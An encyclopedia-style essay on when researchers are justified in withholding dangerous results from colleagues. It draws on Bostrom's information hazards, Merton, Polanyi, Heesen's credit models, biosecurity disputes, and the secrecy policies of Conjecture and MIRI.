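# Secrecy and trust within research communities: when withholding information from colleagues is justified

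## What researchers withhold, from whom, and what trust means here

Secrecy within a research community means that some researchers deliberately withhold results from others. Scientists ordinarily discuss their findings freely and then publish them, so anyone who keeps a result back needs a reason. One reason is that the result could do harm if it spread. Physicists, biologists and cryptographers have all had to decide whether to withhold such results, and more recently, researchers working on artificial intelligence (AI) safety have too. The decision is difficult because researchers must judge how dangerous the result is and whether withholding it would help, and because the people left out are often friends and collaborators working on the same problem.

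In a typical case, a researcher studying how to make AI systems safer notices that an experiment she has planned might also show how to train such systems faster, which she thinks would be bad for the world to learn now. She isn't sure the worry is real. The man at the next desk knows the area better and could probably tell her in ten minutes, but to ask him she would have to tell him what the experiment might show.

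Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, described a similar scenario in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which set out who on its staff could know what. It advised an employee with a possibly harmful idea to go privately to the project lead or an appointed coordinator, and to assume the idea was risky until someone had looked into it. If the idea seemed useful and very unlikely to cause harm, she could discuss it normally. Otherwise, the default was to share it on a need-to-know basis, only with people whose task required it, however trustworthy their colleagues were.

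### Secrecy to prevent harm, and secrecy for other reasons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave the standard definition of an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The restriction to true information matters because people can counter false information by correcting it, without hiding anything. That remedy works for a false report that a drug is safe, which can kill people, but not for an accurate recipe for a poison.

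The definition also concerns risk, so a hazard can exist even if it never causes harm. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects on long-run risks, summarised much of the writing on the subject and passed on the advice to speak only of a "potential information hazard" when there is some chance of harm but no specific reason to expect it. The researcher with the planned experiment is somewhere near the border between a potential hazard and an actual one. Bostrom expressly declined to estimate how such harms compare with the benefits of knowledge. Someone who calls a result an information hazard therefore still has to justify withholding it.

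Taken literally, Bostrom's definition covers more than most people mean by the term. A firm is harmed by true information when a rival learns its production method, and Bostrom's typology of hazards includes the loss of intellectual property alongside what an enemy gains from stolen weapon designs. The definition alone therefore doesn't distinguish a weapons laboratory's secrets from a soft-drinks company's. The difference is who would be hurt if the secret got out. A researcher who keeps a secret to prevent harm is protecting third parties, while a company with a trade secret is protecting its profits. Scientists may also hide a finding until the paper is ready, to protect their priority (the credit for being first), or bury an embarrassing result to protect a reputation.

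These kinds of secrecy also end at different points. Secrecy for priority ends on publication, and a trade secret lasts as long as it gives an advantage. Secrecy to prevent harm should last until the danger has passed, for instance because defenders have repaired the weakness, but for some results the danger may never pass. Researchers can at least test their own motives by imagining that a rival group has found the same thing and also decided to keep it quiet. A researcher who fears harm should be relieved by this, while one who fears for her priority should be alarmed.

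Some organisations and authors explicitly separate safety from self-interest as reasons for withholding information. Conjecture limited its policy to results that could speed up the development of advanced AI, and excluded information that would merely make the company look bad. Keivan Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treated information hazards and commercial confidentiality as separate grounds for withholding. In practice the motives mix. Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, noted that AI laboratories were already withholding code, data and models, often for practical or commercial reasons. They wanted procedures that would stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. A technique for training AI systems faster, for example,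 is dangerous in Conjecture's view and would also be worth a lot of money. A company that withholds it can have both motives, and its own staff may not know which one led to the decision.

### What a restriction can cover

A restriction is any deliberate limit on who may learn a result, its details or its existence, or on when they may learn it. Whittlestone and Ovadya divided release choices into content, timing and distribution. For secrecy between colleagues, it helps to divide content further into the result's existence, the result itself and the method that produced it.

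A case from December 2026 includes nearly all of these. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the names of the algorithms, their own methods and the exact dates of discovery. They restricted access to the findings and had consulted closely with the US government on what to disclose and when. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery was new and valid, but also would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

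It makes sense to treat these layers separately because they are useful to different people. Defenders can act on knowing only that a weakness exists. Anthropic and OpenAI used their announcement to support the government's call for a faster move to newer cryptographic standards, and people can replace a vulnerable standard without knowing how the attack on it works. But revealing that a weakness exists can also do harm. Bostrom observed that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can encourage others to try to reproduce it.

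Knowing that a method exists also gives outsiders clues to what it is. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), collects what outsiders had worked out within days. One respected engineer looked at which algorithms the official guidance flagged and inferred which family the attack probably concerned. A well-known security writer passed on a tip from a source he considered reliable. Either may be wrong, but both made progress without access to the method.

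Conjecture went further and tried to hide the existence of its secret projects as well. Ideally, nobody without a need to know would learn even how many there were. It also presumed that it was hazardous to let outsiders know it was interested in a technique that made training faster, even if the technique was already public. The secret in that case was that a capable group thought the technique worth attention. But the company told its staff not to lie about the policy. If asked directly, employees were to admit that they were following a policy of hiding information and explain why. Conjecture called this openness about keeping secrets "meta-honesty".

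Timing is easier to compromise on than any of the other limits. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that computer security researchers commonly delay or coordinate a release so that others have time to build defences. Navaie proposed a four-level "disclosure ladder" for AI safety research. Its levels between full publication and silence would let authors share material only with vetted people who will try to replicate the work, or state now that the material is restricted and release it later.

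### From whom, and why the nearest people lose out

A researcher might keep a result from her teammates, the rest of her organisation, other specialists in the field, the public, or an adversary, meaning whoever would misuse it. Usually she is worried only about the adversary, but she can't exclude him by name, because he reads what the public reads and may have friends among the specialists. So she withholds the result from the public to keep it from him, and from the field to keep it from the public. The same reasoning extends to her own colleagues. Conjecture concluded that keeping such information from people who could misuse it means keeping it "away from anyone", since every person who knows it is another route by which it can spread.

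The company supported this with arithmetic. If each of *n* people keeps a secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is *pⁿ*. For 30 people, that chance is 74 percent if each is 99 percent reliable, 21 percent at 95 percent, and 4 percent at 90 percent. Five people who are each 95 percent reliable would all keep the secret about 77 percent of the time. These percentages are illustrations, not measurements, and independence is doubtful because people in one office share documents, habits and friends. A leak to someone harmless also falls far short of misuse. Still, adding another person who is 95 percent reliable lowers the chance that the secret is kept.

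In the cryptography case, secrecy meant for attackers similarly restricted what colleagues across a whole profession could tell each other. According to Soghoian, academic cryptographers largely stayed silent. As he understood it, those who knew the details had sworn secrecy and risked losing access to the most significant event of their careers if they spoke. The security community had to work from hints. Meanwhile, the US National Security Agency was weighing rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work with AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* in December 2026. US agencies ordinarily grant clearances only to citizens, so such a rule, though aimed at foreign attackers, would also keep cryptographers from sharing this work with foreign co-authors in their own departments.

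The picture of circles is imperfect, because people further out often learn things that people closer in do not. The head of the internet company Cloudflare said that his firm had received a briefing when most specialists had not. At Conjecture, the list of people who knew a secret could include outsiders and leave out most of the staff, and a junior engineer might know things that a senior one did not. The company insisted that access was not a sign of status, but it is less clear whether people can feel that way about it. Nonlinear's summaries include the point that a private network for discussing risks excludes some people, which may have unwelcome social effects.

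### What it means to trust a colleague

Philosophers generally treat trust as reliance with something added. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that the added element is reliance on the other person's good will. Kant's neighbours relied on him when they used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept late, they could have been disappointed but not betrayed. Philosophers still disagree about what makes betrayal possible.

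According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, people rarely trust one another completely; one person trusts another to do a particular thing, and counts on him to be both able and willing to do it. When a result is dangerous, a researcher has to be more specific about ability and willingness. She has to consider whether her colleague is competent at the science, has good intentions, is able and willing to keep a secret, and has good judgement about what is dangerous. A colleague may have some of these qualities and lack others.

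Good intentions without competence may be the most familiar mismatch. The philosopher Katherine Hawley (2015), in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, described a pleasant person who cannot refuse requests and so does everything late or badly, and another who overestimates his own skill. She suspected that many people fail others in these honest ways far more often than through deceit. An overconfident colleague who is asked whether the experiment is dangerous will sincerely give a firm answer, which may be wrong. Hawley's scheming manipulator has competence without good intentions, as does a brilliant engineer who would take the training trick to a competitor in exchange for a better job.

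A colleague can be an excellent scientist and a kind man but lack discretion, and tell his wife about the project over dinner. Conjecture warned its staff against bragging to romantic partners. It assumed that few people have practice keeping large parts of their working life private, and that most are poor at predicting whether they could. It also listed circumstances that make leaks more likely, such as a secret that is frightening or long-running, or having close friends outside the group that knows. If that is right, discretion depends partly on a person's situation and may change over time.

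A person may have all of this and still lack judgement about what is dangerous. He would never repeat anything marked secret, but he might mention at a conference that his group is trying a certain published technique, because he doesn't see that this should be secret too. Baier gave the similar example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. She means well, but she has misunderstood what the parents left in her care. Baier also noted that a friend who receives a confidence has some freedom to decide when to share it, unless she has sworn absolute secrecy, so anyone who confides in her relies on her judgement as well as her silence. Judgement is probably the hardest of the four qualities to assess, since two careful researchers can disagree about whether a result is dangerous and have no safe way to settle it.

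A person can doubt one of a colleague's qualities without doubting the others. Jason D'Cruz (2020), in a handbook chapter on trust and distrust, noted that distrust may rest on doubts about a person's will, integrity or competence, and that a doubt about competence may be limited to one field of expertise. A researcher who thinks her colleague talks too much at parties can still want him to check her proofs.

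Some cases don't involve trust at all. Hawley imagined counting on a colleague for a reminder about a meeting and being cross when none comes. The colleague never had a duty to give one, so her silence is no evidence that she is untrustworthy. It isn't obvious whether news of a result is a similar kindness or something members of a research group owe each other. A researcher who learns that a colleague is keeping something from him also has to trust that the danger is real, that she has judged it sensibly, and that she isn't simply protecting a paper.

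### The two questions

The first dispute is over when a researcher is right to restrict a result. Those who favour sharing by default argue that research advances and corrects its errors only when results circulate, so anyone who withholds one must show good cause. Others argue for withholding dangerous results, since nobody can take back a disclosure and, for a few results, the possible harm outweighs what colleagues would gain from knowing.

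Views also differ on whether a colleague who finds that a researcher has withheld information from him may fairly conclude that she doesn't trust him. One view is that he may, because people who trust each other and share a goal tell each other what bears on it. The opposing view is that she can think well of him in every respect and still have reason to tell as few people as possible.

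## The case for sharing results by default

### Findings as common property

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) tried to describe the unwritten rules that scientists hold each other to. He thought one could infer them from what scientists praised and what made them indignant. He called one of these rules "communism", meaning common ownership. Every discoverer builds on other people's work, so the discovery belongs to the community. She keeps the recognition, and sometimes her name on a law, but she has no special right to decide who uses the discovery.

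Secrecy breaks this rule even when the person keeping the secret has nothing to gain. Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist, who did not tell other scientists about important discoveries. Scientists admired his talent and perhaps his modesty, but the novelist Aldous Huxley called such a man "selfish and anti-social". Merton thought these words implied that such a man had broken a rule. On this view, a researcher who keeps quiet about a worrying experiment can't excuse herself just by showing that her motives are pure, as Cavendish's probably were.

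Merton also thought openness kept scientists honest. He believed fraud was very rare in science, though he saw no good evidence that scientists were better people than lawyers or doctors. He attributed the rarity of fraud to scientists checking the results of others in their field, which they can do only if those results are shared.

The norm of sharing results has wide support. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen 2017) cites two surveys in which over 90 percent of scientists recognised it. Bright and Heesen (2023) tentatively proposed that this norm separates science from other kinds of inquiry. On this view, a false theory can still be science, provided its author lets others examine it.

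Merton described what scientists expect of each other, and Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, explained why research would come to a standstill if they stopped sharing. He contrasted scientists with a group of women shelling peas, who would shell just as many if they worked in separate rooms. He argued that scientists decide what to do next by looking at what others have just found, so if they were separated they would carry on for a while with the problems they already had, then run out of good ones.

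His other comparison was a giant jigsaw puzzle that many helpers must finish quickly. They can do this by assembling it in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the rest can look for the next step it makes possible. Dividing the pieces among them fails, since few of any one helper's pieces fit together, and giving every helper a full set of duplicates is little better than having one person do it. Nobody knows the final picture, so nobody can assign the steps in advance, and progress is fastest when the person best placed to see each step takes it.

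The strongest part of Polanyi's argument against secrecy among colleagues is that the person holding a result is often not the person who knows what it is good for. If someone helping with a jigsaw puzzle pockets a piece, she knows what is on it, but another helper may be the one who could see where it fits.

Polanyi, though, was mainly attacking proposals by scientists' associations in Britain to steer research towards public welfare, which he thought would paralyse it. The standstill he described results from complete isolation, and a group that withholds one result in fifty is far from that. His jigsaw analogy doesn't show how much harm a single missing piece does, and in some network models less communication sometimes even helps.

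### Knowledge that no single person can check

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued, more radically, in *Epistemic Dependence* that much scientific knowledge would not exist unless researchers relied on each other's word. His main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team had spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. The experimenters couldn't have revised the theory in light of the result, the theorists couldn't have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the machine.

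Hardwig offered two answers to the question of who knows what the paper reports. Perhaps a person can know something "vicariously", by knowing that someone else has the evidence, or perhaps only the community knows it and no individual does. He left the choice to the reader, but the physicists need each other either way. In *Believing on Trust* (2014), the philosopher Klemens Kappel discussed these cases and a later paper by Hardwig from 1991. He found Hardwig's claims sometimes unclear and proposed his own account of how a belief held on trust can be knowledge.

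In a simplified version of a chain that Hardwig described, one researcher knows *n*, another knows *o*, and a third knows that *n* and *o* together imply *p*. The third can reach *p* by relying on the other two. If the first keeps *n* to herself, nobody learns *p*. She can't weigh that loss when deciding whether to share *n*, because she doesn't know that *n* and *o* imply *p*. The third researcher knows the implication but doesn't know that *n* has been found.

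Hardwig argued that physicists accept numbers they have not checked, but this differs from accepting a colleague's word that a result is too dangerous to show them. In the physics collaboration, nobody stopped anyone from checking the numbers, and the collaborators met to argue about the methods of analysis before they published. Hardwig said that scientists rarely repeat each other's experiments, but that they do so when the result is important and "something seems fishy".

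He also argued that a layman, who can't assess an expert's reasons, has to care a great deal about whether the expert is honest and unbiased. This matters less among peers, because they can test one another's arguments and will find out who is arguing in bad faith. A researcher who hides a result from a competent colleague puts him in the layman's position, where he has to judge her character because he can't judge her evidence. Members of a secretive group therefore need to trust one another more than members of an open group do, but have less basis for that trust.

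### Why self-interested researchers share

These arguments explain why a research community benefits from sharing, but not why a scientist who cares mostly about her career would share. Science gives the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first, which philosophers call the priority rule. The philosopher Michael Strevens, whose account Heesen discusses, pointed out that this rule gives a scientist every reason to publish a discovery quickly once she has made it, but also every reason to hide her data, methods and ideas from competitors until then.

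An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Two groups are racing to make the same discovery. If they work in secret, each has a 50 percent chance of eventually reaching it, and if both would reach it, each is equally likely to be first. Each group then wins 37.5 percent of the time, and nobody makes the discovery 25 percent of the time. Suppose that seeing the other group's results raises a group's chance of reaching the discovery to 70 percent. If both share, each wins 45.5 percent of the time. But if only one shares, it wins 32.5 percent of the time and its rival wins 52.5 percent.

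Two rival research groups deciding whether to share their results face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by withholding, whatever the other does, but both do better if both share than if both withhold. Strevens's solution was a social contract in which all the scientists would be willing to sign an agreement to share, and the norm of sharing takes the place of that agreement. The contract depends on sharing being about equally helpful to both groups. A group that is well ahead, and whose results would help its rival far more than the rival's would help it, has less reason to sign.

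Heesen argued that scientists often don't need a contract, because they can publish and get credit for steps along the way. But publishing early can also help rivals. The physicists Schawlow and Townes published the theory behind the laser before anyone had built one, and they seem to have lost the race to build it partly because their paper spurred other teams on. Heesen asked when the credit for an early step outweighs that disadvantage.

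In the smallest version of his model, two researchers, Ann and Ben, compete on a project with two stages, each worth 16 units of credit. The time each needs for a stage is random, with an average that depends on the researcher's speed. Whoever finishes the first stage can either publish it for 16 units, after which both start the second stage together, or hide it and start the second stage alone. If Ann hides it and finishes the second stage before Ben completes the first, she takes all 32 units. If Ben completes the first stage before then and publishes it, she loses the credit for that stage. Neither knows whether the other is hiding a finished stage. The table gives the average credit each can expect, with Ann's first.

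| | Both share | Ann shares, Ben hides | Ann hides, Ben shares | Both hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann works three times as fast as Ben | 24, 8 | 26.25, 5.75 | 23.25, 8.75 | 27, 5 |
| Equal speeds, but the second stage goes three times as fast as the first | 16, 16 | 15, 17 | 17, 15 | 16, 16 |

When Ann is the faster researcher, sharing is stable because each researcher would lose credit by hiding results while the other shares. Ann's credit would fall from 24 to 23.25, and Ben's from 8 to 5.75. Ann would earn the most if both hid their results, but that arrangement wouldn't last, because Ben could raise his credit from 5 to 8.75 by publishing.

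When the second stage is quick, each researcher does better by hiding results. If Ben shares, Ann gets 17 units by hiding and 16 by sharing. If Ben hides, she gets 16 by hiding and 15 by sharing. The same holds for Ben, so both hide, and each ends up with the same 16 units as if both had shared. Everyone waiting for the result loses, because the project takes about 19 percent longer on average at these speeds. One researcher may still be working on a stage that the other has secretly completed.

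The difference lies in how much credit each stage earns for the time it takes. Heesen's condition is that later stages must not earn a researcher more credit per unit of time than earlier ones. Formally, *c<sub>j</sub>λ<sub>ij</sub>* ≥ *c<sub>k</sub>λ<sub>ik</sub>* for every researcher *i*, earlier stage *j* and later stage *k*, where *c* is the credit for a stage and *λ* is the researcher's speed at it. The second case fails this condition because the product is 16 for the first stage and 48 for the second. If the scientific community instead gave 24 units of credit for the hard first stage and 8 for the easy second one, Ann would get 16 by sharing and 14.5 by hiding from a Ben who shares, so she would no longer have a reason to hide.

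In a companion report, *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (2017), Heesen proved that under this condition sharing each stage immediately is the only equilibrium, for any number of researchers and stages. The researchers don't have to be good at calculating. If each occasionally tries the other strategy and keeps it when it works better, they will eventually share nearly all the time.

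The model also predicts where secrecy is likely. Scientists get little or no credit for raw data or details of method too minor to publish, and surveys Heesen cites find that they share such things much less. Sharing is also less likely where the last step earns most of the reward, as it does for companies racing to sell a product. Heesen proposes giving more credit for the earlier and smaller contributions.

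The researchers in this model care only about credit and don't fear what they have found, so the model can't show whether someone who fears harm should publish. It does show why her colleagues might doubt her if she withholds a result and says she is being cautious. When early results earn good credit, she gives up that credit by withholding one, which is some evidence that she is sincere. When the last step earns the most credit, as with a technique for training AI systems faster, a cautious researcher and an ambitious one would both keep quiet, and both could give caution as the reason.

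### What secrecy does to the institution that keeps it

Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), an engineer who had chaired a large research laboratory, argued in *The Weapon of Openness* that secrecy weakens whoever relies on it. The physicist Niels Bohr had called openness the best weapon of a democracy, and Kantrowitz wanted to explain how that could be true of military technology in a long peacetime rivalry. He accepted that openness also helps the adversary, but claimed that the open side gains more. He did not object to keeping submarine positions secret, and he admitted that academics like him start out biased because they owe their careers to publication.

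Kantrowitz's argument rests on a distinction between ordinary errors and cherished ones. People can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone important, but a cherished error is one on which powerful people have staked their prestige, money or political position. In open science, critics attack such errors in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, critics can't appeal to anyone outside, so the dispute becomes a political battle in technical language, and the stronger side wins. Secrecy also holds back new ideas. An inventor whose superiors aren't interested would normally win support elsewhere first, and secrecy makes that much harder. Kantrowitz expected the most damage in projects that attempt a large advance, because these depend most on finding mistakes, whereas a small planned improvement can get by without outside critics.

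Kantrowitz was writing about defence agencies, but a research group of thirty people can also become attached to mistaken ideas, and the director may well favour one of them. If the group works on that idea in secret, outsiders who might have pointed out the mistake never hear of it.

Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts people gradually. In 1982 President Reagan signed an order forbidding officials to classify information in order to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment, and Kantrowitz took this list as a guide to what people actually use secrecy for. He thought people learn to misuse secrecy by seeing others do so successfully and without punishment. Because this takes time, an organisation newly set up in an emergency can work well in secret for some years. He explained the successes of the Second World War this way, and was convinced that the United States would have done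 worse if it had entered the war with an old, well-developed system of secrecy.

He remarked that the general faith in secrecy rests partly on these short-term successes. Sympathetic readers have gone further, arguing that early successes entrench secrecy because the gains come quickly and are visible to everyone inside, while the costs build up slowly and are hard to notice. Once the organisation reveals its early triumphs, it can rely on the reputation they bring while its recent failures remain secret. It may then keep its secrecy long after openness would have served it better.

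The evidence for all this is thin. Kantrowitz gave few cases, and his best one is indirect. Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open research on cryptography because a handful of mathematicians might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that this assumed those countries' secret agencies would miss what a small open group could find, in which case the NSA could miss such things too. But after decades of working in secret, the NSA probably knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. Private companies also develop most of their products in secret, without obviously decaying.

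Those examples count against the claim that the harm from secrecy keeps growing until it outweighs any benefit, though they don't show that secrecy is harmless. If the harm is steady, a group can weigh it once against the danger of sharing and keep the restriction for as long as that danger lasts, but if the harm grows, even a well-justified restriction should have an end date.

### A rule against secret research

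Some institutions have made openness a formal rule. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), a faculty senate resolution whose current version dates from 2016, bars research programmes that require secrecy. The ban applies if any part of the documents that set up a programme can't be published, or if an outside sponsor is likely to delay publication beyond the 90 days it may need to check for its own confidential information. It also applies if a programme depends so heavily on confidential data that a group member without access could not take a full part in all the intellectually significant work.

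The policy allows some exceptions. Researchers may protect the privacy of the people they study. One member of a team may use information under national security controls if it is so peripheral that nobody else is at an intellectual disadvantage. Clinical trials at several sites may delay publication for up to two years. Students, however, may not submit secret theses, and when deciding appointments and promotions, the university disregards scholarly work that its full advisory board can't examine. This last provision affects the incentives Heesen models, since a Stanford professor gets no career credit for results she hides from the board.

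A need-to-know rule like Conjecture's would fail the test about colleagues almost by design if the secret were central to the project. But Stanford wrote its tests for secrecy imposed from outside, by a sponsor's contract or someone else's confidential data. They don't cover a professor who finds something alarming in her own experiment and decides to say nothing. Her silence would conflict with the resolution's general opening principle, that all interested persons should have access to data, processes and results, but it would not make her project secret under the definition that follows.

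### Whether the norm covers dangerous results

The strongest objection to sharing by default is that scientists developed the norm for results whose spread is harmless. Merton wrote of sharing "the wealth of science", and an accurate recipe for a poison is not wealth in that sense. Polanyi's jigsaw has no pieces that can hurt anyone. If it did, it would no longer be obvious that everyone should work in full view of everyone else, including people looking for the harmful pieces.

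Merton came close to the problem in a footnote added after the war, where he observed that the explosion at Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work. But he left the passage on secrecy as it was. Kantrowitz did make an exception for the designs of decoy warheads. Discussing the American plan for a missile shield, he wrote that these designs must remain secret, because an enemy who knew them could tell the decoys from the real warheads. He wanted the basic science behind the decoys to be public, so that citizens could judge whether the shield would work.

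Many machine-learning researchers seem to support both open sharing and checking risky work before publication. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 people in the autumn of 2019 who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, 17 percent of those they contacted. Most favoured sharing every aspect of research openly, but 59 percent also supported prepublication review, a check for possible harm before a paper appears, for work with some chance of adverse impact. Support for openness also depended on what was being shared, as 84 percent thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods but only 22 percent thought they must always share the trained model.

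Defenders of openness can accept an exception for dangerous results and still object to how people would use it. Someone has to decide which results are dangerous, and that judgement can be wrong. If the researcher keeps the result to herself, nobody can correct her. Kantrowitz's cherished errors are a risk here too, since it is flattering to believe that one's work is too dangerous to publish. Even when the danger is real, her colleagues still lack the result and can't check her reasoning.

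Hardwig's chain supports openness less clearly at this point. A researcher who can't foresee the good others would do with her result can't foresee the harm either. That gives her a reason to ask somebody who knows more, such as a colleague at the next desk, but not yet a reason to tell everyone.

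## The case for withholding dangerous results

### What can be dangerous about a result

Even asking a colleague for advice can be risky, because a result can help someone do harm without being a complete recipe. Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by the form the information takes, and four of his types are relevant to what researchers tell one another.

A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A researcher can often avoid this hazard by describing her work without the details. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without them. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, since a well-prepared developer might need only that idea to work out the rest. This second kind of hazard made it hard for the researcher with the planned experiment to consult the man at the next desk.

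An attention hazard can arise from information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm doesn't know which of many methods would work best, and can save himself a long search by finding out what worries experts. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives a historical example, in which American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

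A signalling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person who takes it. Bostrom pointed out that serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks for fear of looking like cranks themselves, which may leave important research undone. Secrecy can also send a signal, because when a researcher suddenly stops talking about her work, her colleagues will guess that she has found something. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. This favours general rules over silence in selected cases, because if a group never discusses its unpublished work, its silence about one project reveals nothing.

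### Mistakes that nobody can take back

The best general argument for restriction is that a researcher can later publish a result she withheld but can't make people forget one she published. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a result does 10 units of good if it is harmless and 100 units of harm if it is dangerous, and that there is a 5 percent chance it is dangerous. Publishing now is worth 4.5 units on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100), so it is better than never publishing. But suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefit from 10 units to 8 and let the researcher find out whether the result was dangerous. She would then publish only if it was harmless, so waiting would be worth 7.6 units on average (0.95 × 8).

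She should therefore wait, even though publishing now is better than never publishing. All of the gain comes from what she learns during the year. If she learns nothing and publishes anyway, the average falls to 2.6 units, which is worse than publishing at once.

Lewis and colleagues also thought that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it, and that information clarifying the danger is therefore very valuable. One of their cases shows that secrecy can make this information harder to get. In 2013 researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. Because no antidote was known, they obtained the journal's permission to publish without the genetic sequence. This severely limited the number of research groups that could work on an antidote.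 When other laboratories tested samples of the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin worked, so the restriction had been less necessary than it seemed.

Timing also matters, because an attempt at secrecy that comes too late can do more harm than none. Lewis and colleagues described the dispute over H5N1, a bird flu that often kills the people it infects but does not spread easily between them. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the virus contagious in a mammal. He and another group, which had reached a similar conclusion by a different experiment, then submitted papers. An American advisory board recommended against publication only after that, and the argument that followed drew in governments and the World Health Organization. Such a public fight shows people who want to do harm which research the experts fear most. Lewis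 and colleagues concluded that, where possible, scientists should think about hazards before they do the work. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a weakness in the screening of synthetic DNA to describe the problem while taking as few steps as possible towards a real biological threat, because a working demonstration can add to the hazard.

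Leaving the decision to the person who made the discovery is also a problem. Lewis and colleagues noted that people who produce dangerous information often have no wish or ability to misuse it, and that their incentives differ from those of the people who would misuse it or try to prevent the harm. Biologists are under pressure to share, since funders increasingly require them to make their data public and universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished work. A researcher who publishes a dangerous paper gets the credit for it, while most of the people it could hurt are strangers. Even an ordinary concern for her career could lead her to misjudge the risk.

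Strangers also receive most of the benefits of research, so this mismatch doesn't prove that scientists publish too much. In the bird flu case, publication might have helped an attacker, but health agencies could also have learned from it which mutations to look for in wild birds. Lewis and colleagues suggested treating nature as one of the "bad actors", since secrecy would make it harder to notice a natural strain becoming contagious. The argument from incentives is strongest when publication could do great harm and its main benefit would be credit for the author.

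### The policy MIRI adopted in 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned many of these worries into a general rule. The nonprofit, then based in Berkeley, California, studied alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to do what people intend. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. MIRI called this research "nondisclosed-by-default". According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first AI research organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly.

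MIRI's aims help explain the policy. Soares called its work "deconfusion", by which he meant making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. When he was ten, he was confused about infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. At twenty he could think clearly about it because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. MIRI hoped to find similar concepts for alignment. In its new programme, it also looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method engineers use to adjust a neural network in many small steps until it performs well. MIRI wanted something as widely applicable but much easier to understand and direct.

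MIRI was in a hurry because it believed that advanced AI could end in human extinction, and it thought it would find the important ideas faster if its researchers didn't have to explain themselves to a wide audience. Soares noted that start-up founders often found secrecy useful for the same reason. He also doubted that outsiders would get much from half-formed ideas. Most scientists could reasonably wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce the physicist Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism to a few equations.

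These two reasons, focus and the low value of rough ideas, would apply equally to a harmless result. They are good reasons not to spend months writing papers, but much weaker reasons for refusing to tell an interested colleague about the work over lunch.

MIRI's other reasons concerned harm. It feared that an insight into how to make AI safe might also help people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. Soares explained the uncertainty by comparing two pieces of mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the square root of "between 4 and 9" is "between 2 and 3". This shows how large the error could be, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself either, but it was central to discovering the machine-learning methods that can. If alignment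 insights were like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible, but if they were like probability theory, publishing them might bring dangerous systems closer.

MIRI did not know which kind it would find, and thought the consequences of a basic idea might take five or ten years to become clear, so it favoured delay, possibly for a very long time. Soares accepted that this fear mattered less if existing methods were already close to producing human-level AI, since new theory would then have little time to influence them. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close existing methods were, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if they were close.

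### Whether secrecy helps people think

MIRI's most unusual argument was that secrecy would help its researchers think. Many of them knew that an idea about alignment might turn out to be dangerous, and Soares reported that they flinched away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined. He worried that the ideas they avoided might include most of the deep insights they were looking for, and he wanted to remove these "walls within their own heads". When MIRI set up closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a long process and general agreement, researchers said they thought more freely and their discussions ranged more widely.

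Under the new policy, a researcher at MIRI could share an idea with colleagues first, and the group could decide later whether it was safe to make public. A strict rule against telling outsiders can make it easier for insiders to talk, because nobody has to assess an idea before mentioning it to a colleague. A need-to-know rule such as Conjecture's loses much of that advantage. MIRI may have lost some of it too, since a former employee later described secrecy among its own staff.

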